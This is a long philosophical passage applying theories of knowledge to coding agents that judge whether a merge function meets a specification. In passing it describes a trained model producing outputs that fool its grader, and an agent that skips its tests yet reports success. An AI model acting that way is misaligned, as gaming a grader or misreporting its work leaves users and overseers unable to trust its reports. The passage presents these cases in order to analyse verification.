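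The words "in the same way" matter. In an example from Robert Nozick, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. But she would then have relied on their word instead of on seeing him, so that possibility doesn't stop her from knowing that he is well. Likewise, an agent that runs a good test can know the result even if, without the test, it would have trusted a colleague's mistaken assurance.

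Mortini (2022), in *Knowledge and Legal Proof Between Modality and Explanation*, retells a counterexample by Chris Kelp. A demon wants Russell to believe it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the clock, and will tamper with the clock if necessary. Russell happens to come down at 8:22, so the demon does nothing, and Russell reads the correct time from a working clock. He seems to know the time, although he would have been wrong if he had come down a minute earlier.

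Defenders of safety can say that the world in which the demon acts isn't close in the relevant way. They then have to explain what makes a world close without first deciding whether Russell knows. Williamson accepts that this often can't be done, and he doesn't offer safety as a test that someone could apply without already having a view about knowledge. Engineers need something more definite, and part of it exists for machine learning.

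### Shortcuts and shifting conditions

Vandenburgh uses safety to explain why machine learning models should be robust. His main example is a model that diagnoses Covid from chest x-rays. Its training images of healthy patients came from one collection and its images of Covid patients from another. The model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the amount of space above the patients' shoulders. It could therefore diagnose patients accurately in practice, but for the wrong reason.

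Tools that highlight the parts of an image that most affected a diagnosis can raise this suspicion, but they are hard to interpret. Vandenburgh recommends using them to find cases in which the model would go wrong. In the study he draws on, DeGrave and colleagues paired healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images, and the model did worse. One can test a model that identifies gulls by the water behind them in the same way, by showing it a warbler in front of that water.

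Using an irrelevant feature isn't always a problem. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 too, and computes

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

The model reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, *z* is either 1 or 1.3, and when *x* is 0, *z* is 0. The model uses *y* but is never wrong, so its verdicts are safe.

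A model can also lose its safety when conditions change. Suppose a Covid detector also labels every SARS patient as having Covid. If a hospital sees one SARS patient for every 1,000 with Covid, about 0.1% of its Covid diagnoses are wrong. If it sees one for every three, 25% are wrong. In the second hospital, even when a diagnosis is correct, the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same diagnosis. Vandenburgh compares this to the fake barn county thought experiment, where a generally reliable ability can't provide knowledge because errors could too easily happen.

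He doesn't require a model to resist every possible attack. Researchers can change an image classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, but people can also be fooled with enough effort, for instance by dressing up mules as zebras. Visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras. He requires only that such tricks be unlikely where the model is used, and securing its inputs may be enough to prevent them.

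When a grader is used to train a model, the model is likely to produce outputs that trick the grader, because training favours outputs that the grader overrates. The grader's verdict on a function the model wrote before this training might be safe, while the same verdict on an identical function written afterwards is unsafe, because the trained model could easily have written something that fools the grader.

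These conditions apply to the model's own verdict as well as to users, because a user who simply accepts the verdict is wrong in exactly the same cases as the model.

### Is generative AI an unsafe source?

Pritchard argues that generative AI is reliable but unsafe. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. A skydiver shouldn't trust it, despite its record. He thinks generative AI is similar because it is indifferent to whether its answers are true. Users therefore can't gain knowledge by trusting it, although they can gain knowledge with its help if they check its answers.

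His argument depends on the premise that models fail easily and in surprising ways, even on the kinds of question they usually get right. He supports it with their tendency to invent facts and sources, and with image systems that describe one picture correctly but fail on another that people can't tell apart from it.

The evidence about images is weak. Pritchard cites the work on single-pixel changes that Vandenburgh also discusses, but that work concerns image classifiers, not systems that generate text. The researchers also had to search for a pixel that would change the answer, and an error that someone has to search for may be very unlikely to happen by accident.

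Invented facts are better evidence, and they are still common on hard questions. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, about 13% of the answers that Claude Fable 5.2 gives are wrong. But an error rate doesn't show how close the correct answers came to being wrong. Two parachute makers could both have a 1% failure rate, one because all its parachutes are close to failing and the other because it packs one in a hundred badly and the rest perfectly.

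Asking each question many times would help distinguish these possibilities. If every answer had an independent 13% chance of being wrong, only about 6% of questions would get 20 correct answers in a row, compared with 87% if the model always got the same 13% of questions wrong. Pritchard reports no such measurements. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how some models are sensitive to small changes in wording, which suggests that at least some correct answers are fragile.

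Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't fully settle the matter, because the other questions a user might easily have asked also affect how safe the user's method is. If the method is to trust whatever the model says, those questions include ones the model always gets wrong. Trusting the model only about capital cities would exclude most of these errors. Some models' confidence also matches their accuracy fairly well, so trusting only their most confident answers could be safer. Pritchard's premise is plausible for obscure facts but too broad as a claim about all generative AI.

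### When the system is the knower

An AI system and a user who relies on its report may form the same belief by different methods. Suppose an agent runs a sound test on its merge function in this session, but in half of its other sessions it skips the test and reports success anyway. The user believes the report, which could easily have been false, but the agent's method of running the test and believing the result may be safe. So the agent could know that its function complies while the user doesn't.

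An agent that approves everything it writes doesn't know that its function complies with the specification, but a user can know this by running a sound check on the function.

Pritchard's argument therefore applies to the system only when it reaches its verdict as he describes, by generating a plausible answer. A verdict based on the result of a check the system ran is not open to this criticism, even though the system generates the text that reports it. The system could still misread the result or use one from an earlier version, so its method includes reading the result as well as running the check.

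### When the claim is a mathematical truth

The safety condition as stated is far too easy to meet for beliefs about compliance. Whether a function complies with a precise specification is a mathematical matter, so a function that complies does so in every possible world. Nobody could then have falsely believed that it complies, so even a belief based on a coin toss would be safe.

The paper *Global Safety* gives the example of Paige, who uses a calculator to work out 12 × 13. The calculator is broken and produces answers at random, but this time it shows 156. Paige's belief that the answer is 156 is true in every possible world, yet she doesn't know it. The same problem arises outside mathematics in the paper's example of Fred, who is colour-blind and believes that a frog is green. He couldn't easily have been wrong, because all the frogs in the area are bound to be green, but he can't tell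 green from red.

The usual fix is to consider other beliefs that the same method could have produced. Paige's calculator could easily have shown 146, and she would have believed it. Pritchard now requires that the person's basis for the belief wouldn't easily have led to any false belief. Williamson considers only claims close to the one believed, but doesn't define closeness precisely.

The basis of a belief is hard to specify. Suppose Tom wants to take his temperature and picks a thermometer at random from a box in which only one works, and he happens to pick that one. He could easily have gone wrong if his basis is any thermometer from the box, but not if it is this particular one. *Global Safety* proposes considering the beliefs that the same competent method could have produced within the same inquiry. Tom's inquiry is about his temperature, so the beliefs he could have formed with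 the other thermometers count. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, doubt that Williamson's and Pritchard's repairs work. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, argues that no existing proposal correctly handles both a case of lucky belief and a case of knowledge.

For a merge function, the question is fairly clear: does the function written for this request meet *S*? We can therefore ask whether the same method could easily have approved a different function that doesn't meet *S*. This depends on how easily the system would have written a faulty function and how easily its check would have passed one.

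Suppose two models each write a `<=` function and run ten tests that contain no ties. The first chooses the operator almost at random and writes `<` 45% of the time. Either operator passes the tests, so this method would approve a faulty function 45% of the time. The second model reads clause 2, works out the required operator, and writes `<` once in a million attempts. Its tests are just as weak, but its method hardly ever approves a faulty function. This explains how only the second model could know that its function complies, even though the two functions and their test results are identical.

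The second model's verdict is safe because that model wrote its function carefully. A user who receives functions from both models and sees only the test results can't tell which model was careful, so the user's verdict isn't safe in the same way.

These percentages are only a guide to safety. Williamson denies that safety is simply a matter of low probability, partly because small risks add up. Someone facing many gunmen may be at little risk from each and still not be safe from being shot.

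### Sensitivity and inserted faults

Nozick's 1981 account has two conditions about what would have happened in other circumstances. The first, which philosophers usually call *sensitivity*, is that the person wouldn't have believed the claim by the same method if it had been false. The second is that they would have believed it if it had still been true in slightly different circumstances.

Dretske defended a similar requirement, in a passage quoted in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, by arguing that reasons you might have had even if the claim were false "aren't good enough". The message on the crashed test runner's screen is a clear example of such a reason, because it would have been the same if the function had reversed ties.

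Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for all knowledge. In Sosa's counterexample, he drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building. He knows it will soon be in the basement, but he would still have believed this if the bag had snagged on the way down. The requirement also has very odd consequences. Under it, an agent could know that its function passed every test, yet not know that the test runner isn't inventing the results, because the agent would still trust the runner if the results were invented.

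Saul Kripke found another problem. Suppose that in Henry's county all the fake barns are green and all the real ones are red. If Henry had been looking at a fake, he would still have believed there was a barn, but not a red one. On Nozick's account, he could then know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn.

These objections matter less when the question is only whether a system has checked that its function complies. If its verdict would have been the same for a faulty function, that is a bad sign. Engineers can test for this by inserting faults into the function and seeing whether the verdict changes, which is called mutation testing. As with safety, the question has to be about a different function, because the original couldn't have failed to comply.

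An engineer can test both of Nozick's conditions by making 100 faulty variants of the function and 100 harmless ones, for example with different variable names. If a grader approves 10 of the faulty variants and 95 of the harmless ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 for functions close to this one. The ratio for merge functions in general may be very different.

The measured detection rate depends heavily on the choice of faults. Suppose 80 of the 100 faulty variants crash or lose most of the records, and 20 reverse ties. Ten tests without ties catch all 80 and none of the 20, a detection rate of 80%. But if nearly all the model's actual mistakes are reversed ties, the tests will catch almost none of them. One way to get realistic faults is to have the model answer the same request many times and use the faulty functions it produces.

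Testing with inserted faults can also overstate how well a model detects faults in its own work. If an engineer changes `<=` to `<` after the model has understood clause 2, the model may notice the mistake immediately. But if the model wrote `<` itself because it misread clause 2, it will probably misread the clause again during the check. To test for this, the engineer should keep each function the model got wrong together with the reasoning that produced it, and have the model judge the function in that context.

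### Success through ability

Sosa later compared knowing to archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target *because of* the archer's skill. A skilful shot that one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back is accurate and adroit but not apt. On this view, knowledge is apt belief. On John Greco's similar account, the person's ability must be the most salient part of the causal explanation of why the belief is true.

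Requiring that a belief be true because of the believer's ability handles Gettier's cases well. Smith reasoned competently, but his belief is true because Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The requirement also handles the case of Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match it. Temp's beliefs are safe, meaning they couldn't easily be false, but he doesn't know the temperature. Similarly, suppose an agent approves everything it writes, and a repair tool always corrects the code before delivery. The agent's belief that the delivered code complies is safe because of the repair tool, not because of the agent's ability to judge code.

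The main difficulty is the case of Henry, who uses his eyesight well and identifies a real barn in a county full of fake ones. His belief seems apt. Sosa accepts that Henry knows there is a barn in front of him, but thinks he lacks a further, reflective kind of knowledge. Others reply that Henry's ability to recognise barns doesn't work in that county, or that luck explains his success better than ability does.

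Learning from other people raises a second difficulty. A visitor who gets correct directions from a passer-by can know the way, even though the passer-by's knowledge seems to explain most of the success. Similarly, when an agent relies on a proof checker, the checker accounts for most of the success, but the agent may still deserve credit for choosing it, giving it the right statement and reading its answer correctly.

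Sosa also divides a complete competence into three parts. A driver needs skill, has to be awake and sober, and needs a suitable road. For a language model, the corresponding parts might be its trained network, its prompt and settings, and the files and tools it works with. In practice, the process to assess would then be the same network under similar settings in a similar working environment, though this division doesn't determine how similar they have to be.

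### No undefeated defeaters

A defeater is a fact that would remove the support for a belief. In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge is true belief whose justification has no defeaters. A fact can be a defeater even if the believer doesn't know about it. The test runner's crash is a defeater for the agent's verdict, because an agent that learned about it could no longer rely on the message.

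Lehrer and Paxson saw that some defeaters are misleading. In their example, someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away and that his twin brother was in the library. But she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Learning only that she said this would undermine the witness's belief, yet the witness still seems to know what happened. A coding agent could be in the same position if someone had mistakenly written to it that its test runner was broken and it hadn't read the message.

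A natural response is to ignore a defeater if some further fact would restore the original support, as the fact that Tom's mother lied does. A fact that only adds new evidence shouldn't count, because that would make the condition too easy to meet. Suppose an agent relies on ten tests, none of which includes a tie. The fact that its function uses `<=` shows that the function handles ties correctly, but it doesn't make the ten tests any more informative about ties.

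Fake barns are harder to classify. Learning that nearly every "barn" in the county is a façade would undermine Henry's belief that he is looking at a barn. Learning that this one isn't a façade would restore his belief, but philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether it would restore his original evidence or just give him the answer.

### Four verdicts on the merge function

Suppose an agent has written a `<=` function that meets *S* and correctly judges that it does. The conditions can give different results depending on how the agent reached that judgment.

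**Weak tests.** The agent chose the operator almost at random and ran ten tests without ties.

The agent relied on a reward model that gives higher scores to functions with longer explanations. Among the requests the agent usually receives, 90% of the functions with high scores meet the specification, because careful models tend to explain more.

**A sound check amid misleading inputs.** The agent has saved 20 versions of the function, 19 of which use `<`. If it checked any of those 19, a storage fault would send the verifier the text of an older, compliant function instead. The verifier accepts only compliant functions. The agent picks a version to check at random and happens to choose the only one that the verifier receives correctly.

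**A checked proof.** The agent proved in Lean that the delivered text meets *S*, and the formal statement is correct.

The table uses the repaired versions of safety and sensitivity, which consider other functions that the agent might have judged.

| Basis for the verdict | Reliable process | Safe | Sensitive | Due to ability | No undefeated defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | Depends which functions count | No | No | No | No |
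| Score driven by length | Yes, on the usual requests | No | No | No | No |
| Sound check amid misleading inputs | Yes in general, no for these files | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Checked proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if using the checker well is enough | Yes |

The ten weak tests may be a good guide to merge functions in general, but they are useless for choosing between `<=` and `<`, so it is unclear whether they count as reliable. The length-driven score shows more clearly why reliability isn't enough. It has a good record, but the `<` version would also score highly if it came with a long explanation.

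The checked proof meets every condition. If the agent had written `<`, Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of compliance. The result depends partly on the assumptions, since the proof would be worth much less if the formal statement had left out ties.

The sound check is the only case in which safety and sensitivity give different results. If the version the agent picked had used `<`, the verifier would have received its actual text and rejected it, so the verdict is sensitive. But the agent could easily have picked any of the other 19 versions and approved a faulty function, so the verdict isn't safe. Such results depend on the details, as Kripke observed about the barns. If the storage fault would also have affected this version had it used `<`, the verdict wouldn't be sensitive either.

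Which answer matters more depends on what the engineer needs to decide. If the decision is whether to deliver this version, it matters most that the verifier received the right text and would have caught a fault in it. If the decision is whether to use the same setup on the other 19 versions, the lack of safety is decisive, because the setup would approve all of them.

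## Can a system establish its own reliability?

Only someone outside those four cases could see that the storage fault replaced files or that the reward model favoured long explanations. The agent has a grader, a test runner and its own judgement, and it needs a way to find out how far it can rely on them.

A system can't show that a grader is reliable by using the grader's own verdicts to check it. Suppose a grader passes 100 merge functions. After each pass, the system writes "the grader passed this function, and it complies", relying only on the grader's verdict to say that the function complies. After 100 entries with no mismatches, it concludes that the grader is reliable. But the entries would match even if the grader were wrong, so they don't support that conclusion.

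### A record that could only come out one way

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no idea whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full, notes that the reading and the tank match, and does the same on many other days. She then concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel used the example to challenge reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight, gauge and use of induction are all reliable, so a simple reliabilist has to say that she now knows her gauge is reliable. Barnett (2013) reports in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* that philosophers widely agree that something is wrong with her procedure.

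In the system's version, both halves of each entry come from the same verdict, so the system will record 100 matches with probability 1 whether the grader is good or bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the record should not change the system's confidence in the grader.

The 100 passes could instead be evidence about the grader. Suppose the system knows from another source that about 70% of its functions comply. A grader that passes 90% of compliant functions and 20% of the rest would pass about 69 out of 100, so 100 passes suggest that the grader in use passes everything.

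In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum describes a version in which the same problem arises without the step from 100 cases to a general conclusion. Roxanne already knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. After one reading, she concludes that it was right, and deduces that it is always right. A system would be in her position if it knew that a developer might have swapped the grader's "pass" and "fail" labels. It can't find out whether this happened by reading one verdict and believing it.

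Titelbaum argues that an investigation can't support a conclusion that it couldn't have undermined. In one of his examples, the King of England wonders whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has them and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The stories happen to be true, but the king learns nothing from them. Similarly, a developer who tells an agent to write a persuasive report that its code meets the specification, whether or not it does, can't learn from the report whether the code complies.

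A system could also skip the record and ask the grader whether it is reliable. Barnett imagines a visitor to an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. The visitor asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves both say yes, and fools say yes half the time. If the visitor initially thought the three types equally likely, a "yes" raises the probability of a knight from 33% to 40% by making a fool less likely, but it doesn't help the visitor tell knights from knaves.

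A system can get a little evidence of its own reliability by checking whether its outputs are consistent. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010), the philosopher Stewart Cohen imagines testing his colour vision by looking at cards and trusting what he sees. He concedes that if the colours don't flicker or change, he gets some evidence that his eyes are working. Similarly, a system could grade the same function twice and see whether its verdict changes. But a grader that always ignores ties would pass this check despite its error.

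### One hundred labels from elsewhere

Suppose instead that a developer draws 100 functions at random from those the grader will judge. She labels each one by running it on many pairs of lists, including pairs with ties, and checking the results. The grader's verdicts match 96 of her labels.

This record could easily have come out differently. It is about 64,000 times more likely if the grader is right 96% of the time than if it is right 80% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for the grader's accuracy is about 90% to 98%.

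The value of a pass is less certain than the grader's overall accuracy. Say 70 of the functions comply and 30 don't, and the grader wrongly fails one of the 70 and wrongly passes three of the 30. Its measured rate of false passes is 10%, but with only 30 faulty functions the interval runs from about 3% to 26%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of about 10, though anything from about 4 to 28 would fit the data reasonably well. To narrow this range, the developer needs to label more faulty functions, which she may have to seek out.

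All of this depends on the labels being independent of the grader. Philosophers often say that Roxanne should have made an independent check, such as with a dipstick, but Titelbaum points out that they say very little about what "independent" means. For a grader, it means at least that the labeller doesn't get her answers from the grader, even indirectly. She should label each function before seeing the verdict, and she shouldn't have a copy of the grader do the labelling. She also has to avoid sharing the grader's mistakes, which is harder to arrange. The annotator who forgot about ties made the same mistake as the grader.

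Inserting faults can give the developer some labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement. If she changes `<=` to `<` in a function with a checked proof, she knows the result is faulty. These labels can show whether the labeller and the grader miss the same kinds of fault, but they can't replace a random sample.

### Where the checking ends

The developer's labels could also be wrong. If up to 2% of them are, the grader's accuracy could differ from its rate of agreement by up to two percentage points, so the range of 90% to 98% widens to 88% to 100%. She could check the labels against a more reliable source, but then she would need a reason to trust that source.

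In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), Crispin Wright describes a sceptical argument that begins with the claim that if someone measures a desk and gets 1.75 metres, their evidence for that length is no stronger than their independent grounds for thinking that the tape measure was accurate and that they used it properly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the general difficulty to the ancient sceptics. Suppose we can trust a source only once we know that it is reliable, and can learn this only by knowing that some of its answers are true. Then we need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on. We don't have infinitely many sources, so eventually we have to go in a circle or rely on something we haven't checked.

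For the merge function, the chain might go from the grader to the labels, then to the program that compares the lists, and then to that program's compiler and the developer's reading of *S*. Following the chain helps because the later links can be much more trustworthy than the grader. A person can read a thirty-line comparison program in full, and other people have used the compiler on a vast number of programs. But each link is fallible, and in the end the developer relies on her own eyesight and memory.

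### Can an unchecked grader give knowledge?

Suppose the grader is reliable, but nobody has measured its reliability. It correctly passes the function, and the system believes the result. Does the system know that the function meets the specification?

Barnett defends the principle that a source's testimony can justify a belief only if one already has justification for believing that the source is reliable. A system that believes whatever the grader's verdict indicates treats the grader as a guide to compliance. If it has no reason to think that the grader is one, its practice conflicts with its own view of the evidence. The principle also blocks bootstrapping, in which a system builds a track record for a source from that source's own testimony, because even the first entry requires prior justification for believing that the source is reliable. The same requirement explains why, in a knights-and-knaves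 puzzle, it is useless to ask an islander whether he is a knight.

This principle leads to the regress of checks. The regress is manageable for a grader, because somebody can label 100 outputs to test it. It is a much worse problem for perception, since we can't show that our senses are reliable without using them. Taken strictly, the principle would also imply that small children lack knowledge, because they have never considered whether their eyes work.

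Many philosophers therefore accept that a source can give knowledge before anyone has checked it, but deny that its track record can then show that it is reliable. A child can know that a wall is red just by looking, and perhaps a system can know that its function complies just by using a grader that is in fact reliable. This fits how people ordinarily talk about knowledge, but it is hard to say where the bootstrapping goes wrong. If the system knows that the function complies and that the grader passed it, it seems able to deduce that the grader was right this time. To hold that the system knows both facts but not that the grader was right, one has to give up closure, the principle that someone with justification for some premises also has justification for whatever they can see follows from them.

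One could instead allow the 100 matches and reject only the inductive conclusion. Cohen replies by imagining an oracle who truthfully tells him that his colour vision is reliable if it works a certain number of times in a row. The last step is then a deduction too, but the reasoning is as absurd as before. James Van Cleve has argued that we may have to accept bootstrapping because the alternative is scepticism. That seems hard to accept when a useless grader would produce the same record.

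Wright ends the chain differently. He observes that the sceptical arguments show at most that we can't get evidence for our most basic assumptions, such as that we aren't dreaming. We may still have a right to accept them. He calls a warrant to trust something that requires no evidence an *entitlement*. Every investigation takes some things for granted, so refusing to do so would prevent any investigation from starting rather than make it more rigorous.

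*Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* describes two problems for entitlement, called "alchemy" and "leaching". Alchemy occurs when a deduction like Roxanne's appears to turn an unearned assumption into a belief supported by evidence. Leaching is the problem that if a basic assumption might be false, every belief that depends on it seems to carry the same risk. *Epistemic Entitlement and the Leaching Problem* (2016) describes the puzzle as how well-supported beliefs could rest on something less secure than they are. The encyclopedia also reports Duncan Pritchard's objection that Wright has shown only that it is practical to make these assumptions, which a sceptic needn't deny.

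Even if entitlement exists, it wouldn't cover a reward model. Titelbaum notes that on Wright's theory Roxanne would need evidence about her fuel gauge, because only fundamental processes such as perception qualify. A language model's nearest equivalent to perception might be reading the text in its context. The model can't check whether it reads correctly without reading something. But developers can check this by giving the model documents and comparing its answers with what the documents contain, which nobody can do for human perception as a whole. So an assumption the model can't avoid may be one its developers can test, though the model would still have to read their results.

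Cohen answers that bootstrapping contains no false step but adds nothing. Suppose he may infer that a card is red from the fact that it looks red. Then, before seeing any card, he can suppose that it looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. He therefore already had whatever justification the test seemed to provide. This agrees with the likelihood ratio of 1, but it means that he can have some justification for believing that his eyes work before he has looked at anything, and he admits that this seems like pulling a rabbit out of a hat. Such justification would be even stranger for a newly trained grader. The system needs evidence that its grader is reliable before it may infer compliance from a pass, and 100 independent labels can provide that evidence.

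### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Wright's *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014) distinguishes having a warrant from claiming one. Someone who sees a blue jay through the window may know it is there without having evidence that her eyes are working. But if she says that she knows, and a friend asks whether she thinks her eyes are working, she can hardly reply that she has no opinion. A system that reports compliance is also making a claim, so a user can reasonably ask what assumptions that claim depends on.

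A system may know that its output meets a specification without being able to establish that it knows this. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) summarises his argument that one can know something without being in a position to know that one knows it. The argument rests on our limited ability to detect small differences and applies to a very wide range of conditions.

Here is a version for a language model. Suppose the model's verdicts on merge functions are reliable enough for knowledge when its context is short but not when it is extremely long, and each added word makes them very slightly less reliable. Assume also that whenever the verdicts are reliable enough, the model can know that they are.

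The argument starts by assuming that whenever a model's verdicts are reliable enough at some context length, the model can know that they are. Suppose it does know this at one such length. Adding one word would barely change its reliability or its confidence. If its verdicts were no longer reliable enough with that word added, the model would still be almost as confident that they were, and it would be wrong. Its belief at the shorter length would then have been too close to error to be knowledge. So its verdicts must still be reliable enough with one more word, and by the same reasoning with each further word up to the longest context, where we know they aren't. The assumption is therefore false, and at some length the model's verdicts are reliable enough but it can't know that they are.

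The argument depends on gradual change, so it doesn't apply to conditions a program can detect exactly, such as whether a file contains the character `<`. But "reliable enough for knowledge" has no such sharp sign, and neither do most of the other conditions on knowledge. A model's confidence could happen to drop at exactly the right word, but ordinary training wouldn't teach the model where to drop it, since nobody knows which word that is.

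Williamson also argues that, for any non-trivial norm, we can't always tell whether we are complying with it. For example, a person can't always know whether they have kept a promise. If a developer instructs a system to report compliance only when it *knows* that its output complies, the system may be unable to tell whether it is following that instruction.

The careful model from the earlier comparison, which writes `<` once in a million attempts, may be in this situation. It meets the conditions for knowledge but has no access to its other attempts. Williamson supports the norm that one should assert only what one knows. Under that norm, the model may properly say "the function complies", but the model that chose its operator almost at random would write the same sentence.

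A system's report of what it did is more useful than a claim to know that its output is correct. For example, the system could report that it took the operator from clause 2, that ten tests passed, that none of the tests included a tie, and that its error rate on ties hasn't been measured. The user can then run a test with a tie or ask for a proof. A stated confidence of 99% would add information only if somebody had compared such statements with independent labels. Adding "I know" makes little practical difference, because the system can't tell whether the claim is true and the user can't check it.

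### What a theory can't prove about itself

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, sets a limit on what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. Let *T* be a consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list, with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". We might like *T* to prove □*P* → *P* for every statement *P*, which would mean proving of each statement that if *T* proves it, it is true. Löb showed that

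if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

So *T* can prove that a proof of *P* would be trustworthy only if it can prove *P* anyway. If *T* could prove that a proof of any statement would be trustworthy, this would include 0 = 1, so *T* would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and add "not *P*" to its axioms. The enlarged theory can prove that *T* doesn't prove *P*. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because *T* proves *P* exactly when adding "not *P*" leads to a contradiction. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. So "not *P*" contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves *P*.

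This affects an agent that wants to approve proofs without seeing them. Suppose it plans to hand its work to a successor that will accept any function with a proof of compliance in *T*. The agent can't prove in *T* that every statement the successor proves will be true. It could use a stronger theory. For example, set theory with suitable extra axioms can prove that Lean's logic is consistent. But the stronger theory has the same limitation.

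Once Lean has checked a proof that the merge function complies, the agent can use that result directly, without first proving that Lean proves only truths. The theorem doesn't cast doubt on that proof or imply that *T* contains errors. It also doesn't apply to reward models and test suites, whose error rates people can measure by experiment, or to bugs in the program that runs Lean's kernel.

Even if *T* proved its own soundness, the proof wouldn't be very reassuring. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that everything it proves is true, so such a proof wouldn't help anyone who wondered whether *T* was sound.

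### Passing a claim through a tool

Coding agents often call other programs, some of which are language models. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that such calls can make a weak claim look well supported. In one of its examples, an agent calls a tool named "risk_assessor", which only sends the question to another language model. That model guesses "High risk". The surrounding software adds this answer to the agent's context as a tool result, just as it would add a reading from a database, and the agent treats the guess as an observation.

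One paper uses the term "semantic laundering" for treating a claim as better supported merely because it has crossed a trusted interface. By the paper's definition, only new observations or new, validated inference rules can increase a claim's support. It proposes labelling each tool as an *observer*, such as a sensor or database query, a *computation*, such as sorting, or a *generator*, such as a language model. Under this scheme, a generator's output should never count as an observation.

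Their theorem is that circular justification is inevitable if the software does not distinguish the agent's claims from its tools' claims, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets language models' claims affect the standing of other claims. In such software, an agent can propose that its function meets the specification, have a second model agree, and record the agreement as evidence.

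The route a claim takes does not add to its support. If the tool calls the same model again and always gets the same answer, the likelihood ratio is 1, as in the bootstrapping record. The interface should therefore label whether "all four clauses met" came from running the function or from a model's opinion. These labels would be easy to add and would prevent agents from confusing the two.

A second model's verdict can be good evidence, contrary to Romanchuk and Bondar's further claim that a generator's support is always weak and that even an ideal language model couldn't change this. In the earlier calculation, a pass from a second grader with independent errors raised the probability of compliance from 66% to 90%. The agent observes this pass, which supports compliance if compliant functions pass more often than noncompliant ones. A thermometer's reading is evidence for a similar reason.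 People trust thermometers because someone has compared them with known temperatures, and a developer can compare a model's verdicts with independent labels.

The proof of the theorem also assumes, without enough justification, that two claims of the same *type* come from the same *process*. One witness can corroborate another even though both give testimony. Classifying two models' claims as the same type doesn't show how much the models' errors overlap.

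Romanchuk and Bondar also say that separating observers, computations and generators would systematically exclude the conditions for Gettier cases. The crashed test runner is a counterexample. Its message "all tests passed" came from a real test run, so the software would correctly label it as an observation or a computation, even though that run was from last week and tested a different function.
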